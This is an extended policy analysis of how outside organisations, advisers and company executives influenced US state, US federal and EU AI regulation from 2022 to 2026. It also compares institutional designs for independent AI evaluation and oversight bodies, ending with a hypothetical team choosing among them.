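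The cases below are well known mostly because policy changed. They can show how organisations influenced policy, but not how often those close to government, or independent of it, succeed.

### RAND and the 2023 reporting rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) required the Commerce Secretary to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

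Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, made six proposals to a Senate subcommittee 41 days before the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed in a letter that the order "captures all six" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The table compares the order with Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

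| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who uses them for very large computations | Required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, and asked Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers |
| Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Made developers report what protection they had, without setting a minimum |
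| Have independent assessors check models during training and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Made companies report their own test results, with no power to hold back a release |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies could share safety problems | No such safe harbour in section 4 |
| Make sellers of synthetic genes and gene synthesis machines check their customers | Ordered a screening framework for gene sellers, and told agencies to make federally funded researchers buy from sellers that follow it |
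| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Covered by the same framework, with no length set in the order |

The order addressed the subjects of five proposals but adopted none at full strength. Even its cluster-reporting requirement, the closest match, set a higher threshold. Ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁰ operations per second only if each managed 10¹⁶, several times more than Nvidia's best chip at the time. A cluster at the order's threshold could in theory train a 10²⁶-operation model in about 12 days. Cruz's comparison therefore overstates what RAND got.

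RAND's own statements confirm that it contributed to the order. According to Cruz's letter, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, said days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the draft. A spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked mainly on section 4. Cruz's reading of these reports deserves some suspicion because he was attacking the order as a cover for censorship.

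RAND's influence is harder to judge. The number 10²⁶ appears in both texts, which suggests that RAND contributed it. But if RAND staff were already helping the White House in September, the testimony could have repeated a figure from the government's draft. The government could also have chosen the number independently, since it is round and, as Alstott described it, several times larger than any AI system made before. Screening of synthetic genes was an older idea, on which the US government had issued voluntary guidance in 2010. RAND probably affected the wording and speed of section 4 more than the decision to have a reporting rule.

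RAND's staff were unusually well placed for an outside organisation because Alstott and Matheny had both worked in Biden's White House. Their access to Congress was also good, but it achieved less. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony by Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Congress still passed no licensing law, and the order didn't include a licensing requirement either.

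The White House said in January 2024 that developers had begun to report under the order. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent rule. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule would have required companies above the thresholds to report every quarter and was still a proposal in November.

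The legal basis for Biden's order was also in dispute. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. A Mercatus Center brief argued that earlier presidents had used the act for concrete supply problems and that it didn't authorise parts of the order.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after it was issued, so no court had to settle the question. He later reported the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order on AI resemble tasks in Biden's, but developers' participation in the new model reviews is voluntary.

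### CSET and the chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the restrictions worked together to block China's access to the chips that advanced AI needs, the tools for making such chips, and the parts for building those tools. According to Ambrose's *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (2022), companies had to stop some of their work in China immediately unless they got an exemption.

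CSET, the Georgetown research centre, contributed research and people. Its analysts had spent several years mapping the chip supply chain, and a report described on its website found that the Chinese military relied on American technology and on chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. This finding was useful to officials because it suggested the restrictions would work.

Matheny, who founded CSET, held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Saif Khan, who had written about chips at CSET, became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in April 2021. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) uses released government documents to show how Matheny also brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying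 Buchanan while he was on loan to the White House, and the government reimbursed the university each month. The Examiner also cites Semafor, which called him "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". His statement addresses the suggestion that CSET or its main donor gave him orders, but he didn't need orders to use what he had learned at CSET.

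The movement of CSET staff into government is well documented, but CSET's effect on the decision is less clear. Ambrose names Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls. An account in the NZ Herald described them as the culmination of the administration's worries about China's technological ambitions. Matheny had left the White House four months before the controls were announced. Three weeks after the announcement, Alan Estevez, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, spoke at a public event recorded in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Many officials were involved, and an administration this worried about China would probably have restricted some technology without CSET. CSET's work more plausibly helped officials decide which technology to restrict.

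How much credit CSET deserves also depends on what counts as its work. Reports that officials relied on clearly count. Responsibility for the judgement of a former employee who now works for the president lies mostly with him and the president. If a centre claims credit for everything its former staff do well, it should also accept blame for their mistakes.

The chip export controls have survived a change of president, with some changes. The Biden administration closed loopholes in them in October 2023. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the Trump administration further restricted some shipments of chipmaking equipment, while Liza Tobin, a former White House China director, complained that the administration had given China a way around its shortage of AI chips.

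In May 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a rule that Biden's officials had issued that January to limit chip sales to most of the world. The Examiner calls it "the rule restricting chip exports", which could give the impression that the separate 2022 controls are also gone. Those controls probably lasted longer than Executive Order 14110 because many Republicans also wanted to slow China's progress.

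### Company executives and the 2026 executive order

AI governance organisations compete with people who can reach a president without research papers. Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as key figures in lobbying Trump not to sign it.

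Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 11 days after Kahn's article. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the cut in early access from 90 days to 30 and the exclusion of compulsory licences as more favourable to industry.

The lobbying plausibly influenced the final text, but this is unproven because industry groups had also pressed for a shorter period. A few weeks of pressure, whatever its source, appear to have changed a rule that would have affected every leading developer. No think tank in these cases influenced a sitting president that quickly. The change may not last, since a later president could cancel this order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

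### The independent chairs of the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places broadly worded duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and calls for a code of practice to explain how to meet them. In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code.

The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also led the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the British think tank, was a vice-chair. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaigners against corporate lobbying complained that this gave the developers an advantage.

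These advisers influenced the text directly because they wrote it. The chairs were independent in that they kept their outside jobs and controlled the drafting, but the Commission chose them, set the timetable and, with EU governments, had to judge whether the result was adequate.

The drafts changed a lot under pressure. In March 2025 the third draft made it optional for companies to consider some risks, including large-scale discrimination, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It requires the companies behind the most capable models to assess four risks: biological and other weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These companies are also expected to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

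OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

The EU would have had some AI code of practice without these chairs, and the Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafting had failed. The chairs mainly influenced the details, such as the four risks and the use of outside evaluators. The code is based on the AI Act, which the EU's Parliament and member governments would have to agree to change, so it is better protected than an executive order. Policymakers could still weaken the code by revising it or enforcing it lightly.

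### California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

Advocacy groups had their clearest chance to influence AI policy in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the AI bill SB 1047. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action.

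The bill covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the US House. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

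The advocates of SB 1047 had persuaded the legislature but not Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, which made it hard for the bill's opponents to call the group a front for its sponsors.

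The group's final report, published in June 2025, favoured openness over direct control. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that governments collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns and outsiders who test models. It didn't endorse a particular bill.

Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, and expanded it to follow much of this advice. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored this one, together with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, while business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

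SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops its requirement for a shutdown capability. Legislators also removed a requirement for annual audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version of SB 53.

The governor's announcement presented the law as building on the working group's report, so the group's influence is easy to trace. The bill came from Wiener and its sponsors, and the group had no vote. The report made it easier for Newsom to sign an AI safety law after vetoing SB 1047, and he would have been less likely to commission it if the legislature hadn't passed that bill. Neither the advocates nor the experts could probably have got the law passed alone.

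### New York and the attempts to block state laws

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill, and AI safety groups backed it. The legislature passed it in June 2025 over the objections of technology companies and investors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

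Bores's role drew opposition. When he ran for Congress, a political fund backed by technology investors announced that it would spend money to defeat him. Think tank researchers who write similar proposals seldom face that kind of opposition, which may be one reason why they propose more than legislators adopt.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. According to a news report by the American Institute of Physics, Congress considered a ban on them twice in 2025, at the White House's urging, and dropped it both times because members of both parties objected. After the second attempt, Trump signed an order that threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions a further plan, from March 2026, which recommended that Congress take a single national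 approach.

State laws have so far survived pressure from a hostile president. They haven't yet faced a change of governing party, because Democrats have controlled both California and New York since the bills were introduced. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide how firmly to enforce SB 53.

### The audit laws of 2026

Measures in several states the following year included the audits that California dropped from SB 53. The table uses the summary of these measures in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

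| State | Measure | What it does | Must developers use an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | HB 797, April 2026 | Lets a state commission study whether independent verification would be useful | No |
| Connecticut | HB 5222, May 2026 | Starts a trial with up to five expert bodies that test AI systems against state standards | No duty to use one in the summary |
| Illinois | SB 315, July 2026 | Makes large developers have their assessments of catastrophic risk audited every year from 2028 | Yes |
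| California | SB 813, September 2026 | Lets a state agency recognise expert, independent verifiers | No |
| California | AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No |

Only Illinois requires audits. California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against a standard, but does not require developers to use them. Counting every law that mentions independent checks would therefore exaggerate how much policy has changed.

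SB 813 also shows that a proposal can pass after losing a provision that appealed to companies. Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in 2025 with backing from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. The early version would have given developers some protection in court if a recognised body had certified their models, and critics called this protection a shield against lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues mention no such protection in the version that passed. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405.

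Fathom has a good claim to have popularised the idea, because it was promoting such bodies before the 2026 laws passed. It commissioned polling in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of them. Fathom had an interest in a favourable result, but a separate Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards for developers even if this slowed AI development. With such broad support, legislators might have acted without Fathom, though perhaps they would have designed the laws differently.

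Congress is considering whether the government should license verifiers to check AI developers. A draft bill from June 2026 would give CAISI the main role in licensing them. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be checked every six months by a body licensed by the Commerce Department. Neither has become law.

Kalkar and colleagues complain that "momentum is outpacing design", because nobody has settled the standards that verifiers should apply. They also object that most of these measures focus on catastrophic risks and a few leading developers, and leave out companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring. Some of the group work for evaluation organisations that would gain from a wider remit, but their complaint about standards is still strong. Illinois has told companies to start having their assessments audited in 2028, whether or not anyone has agreed on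 what a good audit contains.

### How a company safety policy became a legal duty

METR pursued one idea with both companies and governments while remaining independent of them. In 2023, while still part of the Alignment Research Center, it argued that each AI company should state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a company might commit to storing a model more securely once tests showed that it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. METR called this a responsible scaling policy.

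The idea spread in four steps:

1. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked METR's team for its help. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, each with its own version.
2. The British government listed this kind of policy among good safety practices before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.
3. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind.
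4. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 turned them into something close to a legal duty in 2025. The code expects a "safety and security framework" and SB 53 requires a "frontier AI framework". New York's amended law has a similar requirement.

Anthropic's acknowledgement makes the first step easy to trace. The later steps are harder to trace because METR was no longer the only organisation promoting the idea, and companies had their own reasons to adopt it, since a voluntary policy can make legislation look less urgent. But METR published comparisons of the companies' policies, which showed legislators that several leading developers already did something similar. Legislators could then answer the claim that the duty was impossible by pointing to those companies.

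This history also limits what the laws require. SB 53 lets developers set their own danger thresholds and change their frameworks if they publish the changes and the reasons. Anthropic already had a detailed policy, so it could support the law with little added burden. The law matters more for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or would quietly abandon its policy when a competitor moved ahead.

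Ending companies' duty to write a framework would now take separate decisions in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, and even then they might keep their policies. In return, METR gave up control over the details. It can criticise a weak framework, but the company writes it and public officials decide whether to act.

### Speed, durability and dependence

The table brings the cases together. "Position" describes the advisers at the time, because several of them later moved.

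| Case | Position | Route | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and Executive Order 14110 | Outside government, led by former White House staff | Drafts for officials, and testimony | Reporting duties, October 2023 | Revoked after 448 days, though its 10²⁶ threshold reappears in state law |
| CSET and the chip controls | University centre whose staff joined the White House | Research and loans of staff | Export controls, October 2022 | In force, with changes under two presidents |
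| Executives and Executive Order 14409 | Companies with direct contact with the president | Lobbying | Shorter access period and no licensing, June 2026 | Not yet tested by a new president |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside experts whom the Commission appointed | Drafting the text | Code published in July 2025 | Tied to EU law, but open to revision |
| Sponsors of SB 1047 | Advocacy groups | Bill in the legislature | Vetoed in September 2024 | Some parts returned in SB 53 |
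| Working group and sponsors of SB 53 | Experts whom the governor chose, and advocacy groups | Report, then bill | Law signed in September 2025 | In force, with no change of governor yet |
| RAISE Act | Legislators with outside support | Bill in the legislature | Signed in December 2025 after changes | Not yet in effect |
| Fathom and SB 813 | Nonprofit outside government | Bill in the legislature | Voluntary scheme, September 2026 | Too new to judge |
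| METR and company safety policies | Private evaluator close to companies | Companies, then governments | Duties in the EU, California and New York, from 2025 | Spread over several jurisdictions |

The quickest results came through the executive. An order came six weeks after Alstott's testimony on the same subjects, while Wiener took almost 20 months to get from SB 1047 to a signed law. METR's idea took about two years to reach American law. An organisation that expects dangerous models within a year could sensibly prefer a fast route, even if the result may not last.

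How long a policy lasts seems to depend more on its legal form and who supports it than on where the adviser worked. A president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a new vote in the legislature. The chip controls also came from the executive branch, but they survived because politicians in both parties wanted them. A well-placed adviser might therefore spend some of her time persuading the other party, which takes little effort while her own side is in power and becomes much harder after an election.

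These comparisons rest on nine cases over about four years, and most of the results are too recent to test properly. The state laws also passed where one party controlled the government, so they are weak evidence of what outsiders could achieve in a state with divided government.

Insiders and outsiders needed each other in most of the cases. White House officials who wanted to restrict chips could draw on research that CSET had begun before they took office, when nobody in government was asking for it. If the AI Act hadn't called for a code, the EU's chairs would have been writing an ordinary report. In California, the sponsors brought the bill and pressed for it, and the governor's experts gave him a version he could accept.

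This dependence gives insiders a large say in which proposals survive. Newsom picked the experts, and the law he signed, SB 53, was much gentler than the one he had vetoed. Outsiders can wait or try elsewhere. Supporters of compulsory audits got them in Illinois ten months after California left them out of SB 53.

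## Can one organisation have both access and independence?

CAISI has access, but officials can silence it. Most think tanks can publish freely but see little secret information and few unreleased models. Several designs try to give one organisation both access and independence, usually by setting limits on its sponsor in advance.

One useful comparison between such organisations is who can remove their members and who pays them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for AI companies, calling for outside checkers whom the company neither pays nor directs, even if they work inside its building.

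### FFRDCs

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, gives FFRDCs more access than ordinary contractors have to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, an FFRDC must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It can't use its privileged access to compete with private companies, and it generally works for anyone other than its sponsor only when private firms can't do the job.

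The limits on an FFRDC's other work make its access acceptable to companies. A missile manufacturer will show its designs to the centre more willingly if the centre can't later bid against it. AI developers would have a similar worry about a tester that also sold safety advice to their competitors.

The regulation encourages long relationships because they attract good staff and let those staff learn the sponsor's problems. An agreement can last up to five years, and before renewal the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre. An analyst can therefore deliver bad news about one project without putting the whole centre at immediate risk, though the centre will still want a good review.

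The rule does much more to keep commercial interests out than to protect a centre from its own sponsor. It gives the centre no right to publish, and the sponsor can keep the evidence secret. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, the FFRDC that Mingyan Liu suggested for the NSA's AI assessments. In the late 1990s the laboratory's staff took part in a review of a disputed missile defence test, and Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, later accused the reviewers of covering up the test's failure. MIT wanted to investigate, but the Defense Department, which sponsors the laboratory's work, refused for years to open the classified material that could clear the laboratory. Investigators who eventually saw the material found no misconduct.

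An FFRDC gets a mixed result on the test. Its operator employs the analyst, so the sponsor can't simply dismiss her, but the government can withdraw her clearance and pays for nearly all her work.

### JASON

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, chooses its own members. They have security clearances but keep their university jobs, and meet mainly in the summer to study questions from defence and other agencies. MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs FFRDCs, manages the contract. A member whose report displeases the Pentagon may lose a summer's consulting fee but would keep their university salary.

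The group praised recent progress in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, in an unclassified report for the Pentagon dated January 2017, but warned that such systems were hard to explain and verify.

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), then JASON's main sponsor, asked the group to accept three new members it had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its sponsorship. A more senior research office in the Pentagon then became the group's sponsor. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew the contract, saying it needed only one study rather than several. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, stepped in to keep the group going.

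JASON kept control of its membership both times, but it survived because another agency wanted its advice. An AI panel on this model should find a second interested agency before it refuses a request from its main sponsor. The NSA and the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would both be plausible choices.

DARPA's request in 2002 had some basis. Its leaders thought JASON had too many physicists and too little expertise in newer fields, and people who choose their own colleagues tend to choose people like themselves. This problem could be worse in AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found close social ties between evaluators and staff at AI companies, along with similar ideas about which risks matter. A self-selecting panel could easily keep out anyone who disagreed. JASON's members also work part-time, which suits a summer study of a hard question but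 not testing a new model every few weeks.

### A law for CAISI

Two proposals from the House of Representatives would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks. The table compares them. Its information on the draft act's funding comes from FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
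|---|---|---|
| Where CAISI would be | In NIST, as now, with a study of whether to move it | In the Commerce Department but outside NIST |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 |
| Main change to its job | Writes most of its present work into law | Licenses and oversees the private bodies that audit leading developers |
| Progress | Passed unanimously in committee in June 2026 | Split into 11 separate bills |

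The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill requires the Commerce Secretary to set up a federal AI security centre within 60 days of the bill becoming law, according to the text from the House Science Committee. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the funding to $100 million and one to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He called $20 million insufficient but said nobody yet knew the right amount.

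PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, reports that the section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorises money for six. If that is right, CAISI would need Congress to renew its legal basis in the early 2030s.

Obernolte wrote the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and they released the draft for comment in June. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, which Transformer says left it almost no chance of Democratic support in the current Congress. They split the bill so that each piece could go to the right committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the pieces had reached the House floor by 17 September, although Obernolte said they might be recombined for a vote in December.

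Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate's version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Any of these bills that isn't law when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models, but thinks a Democratic Congress and a Republican president make the timing uncertain.

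### What could a statute stop?

Obernolte wants a law mainly for continuity. He told a hearing that it was unhealthy for each new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Under a statute, a Commerce Secretary could no longer close CAISI or change its purpose just by announcing it, and experts might be more willing to leave well-paid jobs for a centre that Congress had promised to keep.

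It would have done much less about the events of 2026. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A secretary under pressure from the White House could still ask a director to resign after four days. As Transformer and Roll Call describe the two bills, neither gives the director a fixed term or the centre a right to publish.

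Congress could require CAISI to publish an assessment of every model it tests, with secrets removed, and to tell the relevant committees whenever an official blocks a report. It could also give CAISI's director a fixed term, but that would be harder to enforce. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. Congress may have more room to protect a more junior official like CAISI's director, but a future president could still challenge the law in court.

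A law also can't make officials listen. Agencies or Congress could send the important decisions elsewhere, as Executive Order 14409 did with cyber assessments. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA, not CAISI, for review before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

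A law would not guarantee money either. When Congress authorises $20 million a year, it permits spending up to that amount, but it decides separately each year how much to provide. CAISI could end up like the Office of Technology Assessment, which still exists in law but has no money or staff.

A statute can also lock an organisation into the wrong role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that he supported a law for CAISI but that the centre should concentrate on standards. If the law followed his preference, a later administration that wanted more testing might have to amend it first.

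### Verifiers that companies pay but do not choose

A company that picks and pays its own checker can hire a different one after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

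Their plan for independent verification organisations keeps the companies' money and removes their choice. It would work as follows:

1. A law makes AI companies pay fees into a common fund, in proportion to the checking they are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which verifiers qualify, and for what kind of work. A verifier that qualifies to test AI tutors in schools couldn't automatically test hacking skills.
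3. A separately governed administrator takes bids from qualified verifiers and assigns one. The company can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays the verifier for completing agreed stages of the work. The verifier earns nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more faults.

Verifiers also couldn't sell companies advice on fixing the problems they find. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block them.

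The rules on access are just as important, because a verifier the company didn't choose may get less cooperation than one it had chosen. The verifier would write a plan stating its question, its methods and the information it needs. The oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms.

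Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. It asks for a version without safeguards, but the company offers only the public version. The arbitrator could order the company to provide the unrestricted version on an isolated computer. If the company still didn't provide it, the verifier could report that it lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

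The plan would make verifiers more independent of companies but give the public less to check. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if someone had to act on it. The public would get a short statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limits, plus anonymous findings combined from many assessments. METR can publish far more about Anthropic under its current agreement.

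It would also leave verifiers dependent on whoever runs the oversight body. One of the paper's main precedents is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is funded by fees those companies must pay. But the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget and can remove its members, and it dismissed the chair in 2021. An oversight body for AI could likewise be independent of AI companies and still have its leader removed for political reasons. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that protecting the body from political shifts might be wise, and they list political and ideological conflicts as a problem for further research.

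Meta's Oversight Board, the paper's example, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has the reverse weakness. Meta can't easily remove a member, because a trust holds the members' contracts and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one. The trust began with $130 million over six years, but Meta decides whether to add more, so it could let the board run out of money.

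Most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet. Illinois's audit law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers but names no authority to approve them. A pooled fund would not give verifiers access to classified files either. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, and he is clearly right that most of them lack the clearances.

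### Independent authors with a government secretariat

The International AI Safety Report separates its writers from its organisers. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair. UK AISI hosts the secretariat, which handles the schedule, the drafts and the comments. Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel that reviews the text, but the writers have the final say over its content.

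This protects Bengio's writers from a veto and from having to bargain with governments over wording. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Their approval makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but it also gives each government a chance to weaken a sentence.

The second full report, published in February 2026, tested the rule. The United States declined to back it, according to TIME, but about 30 other countries and international organisations did. If the report had needed every government's approval, it might have been published late or not at all. But without US backing, American officials could ignore it more easily.

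Governments listen to the authors, but the authors get little privileged information. They mostly assess published research, so the design suits a review of what scientists already know but not tests of unreleased models. Most of them have jobs elsewhere, which protects them much as university posts protect JASON's members. But someone still has to pay for the secretariat, and a British minister who disliked the report could decline to fund another edition. Civil servants who collect the literature and manage the comments can also affect the text a little, though they have no vote on it.

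### One organisation for the public and one for government

If a group campaigns in public, officials may treat its technical advice as lobbying, a problem it can try to solve by setting up a second organisation. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored California's vetoed AI bill, set up the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington body to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026).

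People from government run the Frontier Security Institute. Its director, Isaac Harris, commanded a US Navy destroyer and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and its chief operating officer is a former acting Commerce Secretary. In July it named 14 fellows with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and technology, who will support its assessments, war games and briefings.

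The division lets each organisation do something that would embarrass the other. The Center for AI Safety can criticise the administration without its own staff having to brief the same officials privately the next day. The Frontier Security Institute can work behind closed doors while its parent campaigns. In the *Frequently asked questions* on an early version of its website, the institute claims that its independence lets its analysis reach government "without being mistaken for advocacy". It also describes combining findings from AI developers that can't legally share them with each other.

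The institute's main weakness is its source of funding. *Leadership built for this mission*, another page of Frontier Security Institute's early site, says the Center for AI Safety funds the institute and calls it an "independently governed affiliate" with its own leadership and editorial standards. But the July announcement places it "at the Center for AI Safety", whose director says it extends the centre's mission. An official who distrusts the centre will quickly find the connection, and the centre could close the institute by withdrawing its money.

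The institute is also tied to other organisations through its fellows, who typically have main jobs at places such as universities, AI companies and defence contractors. Frontier Security Institute's *Four programs. One shared workflow* lists a programme for testing models for the Pentagon that the institute runs with Scale AI, which has its own commercial interest in testing. If the institute combines several developers' findings and removes their names, readers can't tell which company supplied a reassuring result. None of this shows that its work is biased, and the institute is only a few months old. A pair of organisations with different funders would be more convincing, because a sponsor angry with one couldn't also close the other.

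### An illustration: where should a twelve-person biology team go?

The team in this example is invented, and so are its figures. Its twelve members test whether AI models give dangerous help with biology. They spend $4.8 million a year, or $400,000 a month, and have $1.2 million in reserve. Two companies let them test models before release. Their present grant is ending, and they are considering three designs:

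- **FFRDC.** They join an existing centre as a small programme, with one federal sponsor.
- **Verifier.** They become an independent verification organisation and carry out 12 assessments a year at $400,000 each, paid from a pooled fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose.
- **Pair.** They split into a public nonprofit of eight people, with $3.2 million a year from a foundation, and an affiliate of four people with a $1.6 million government contract.

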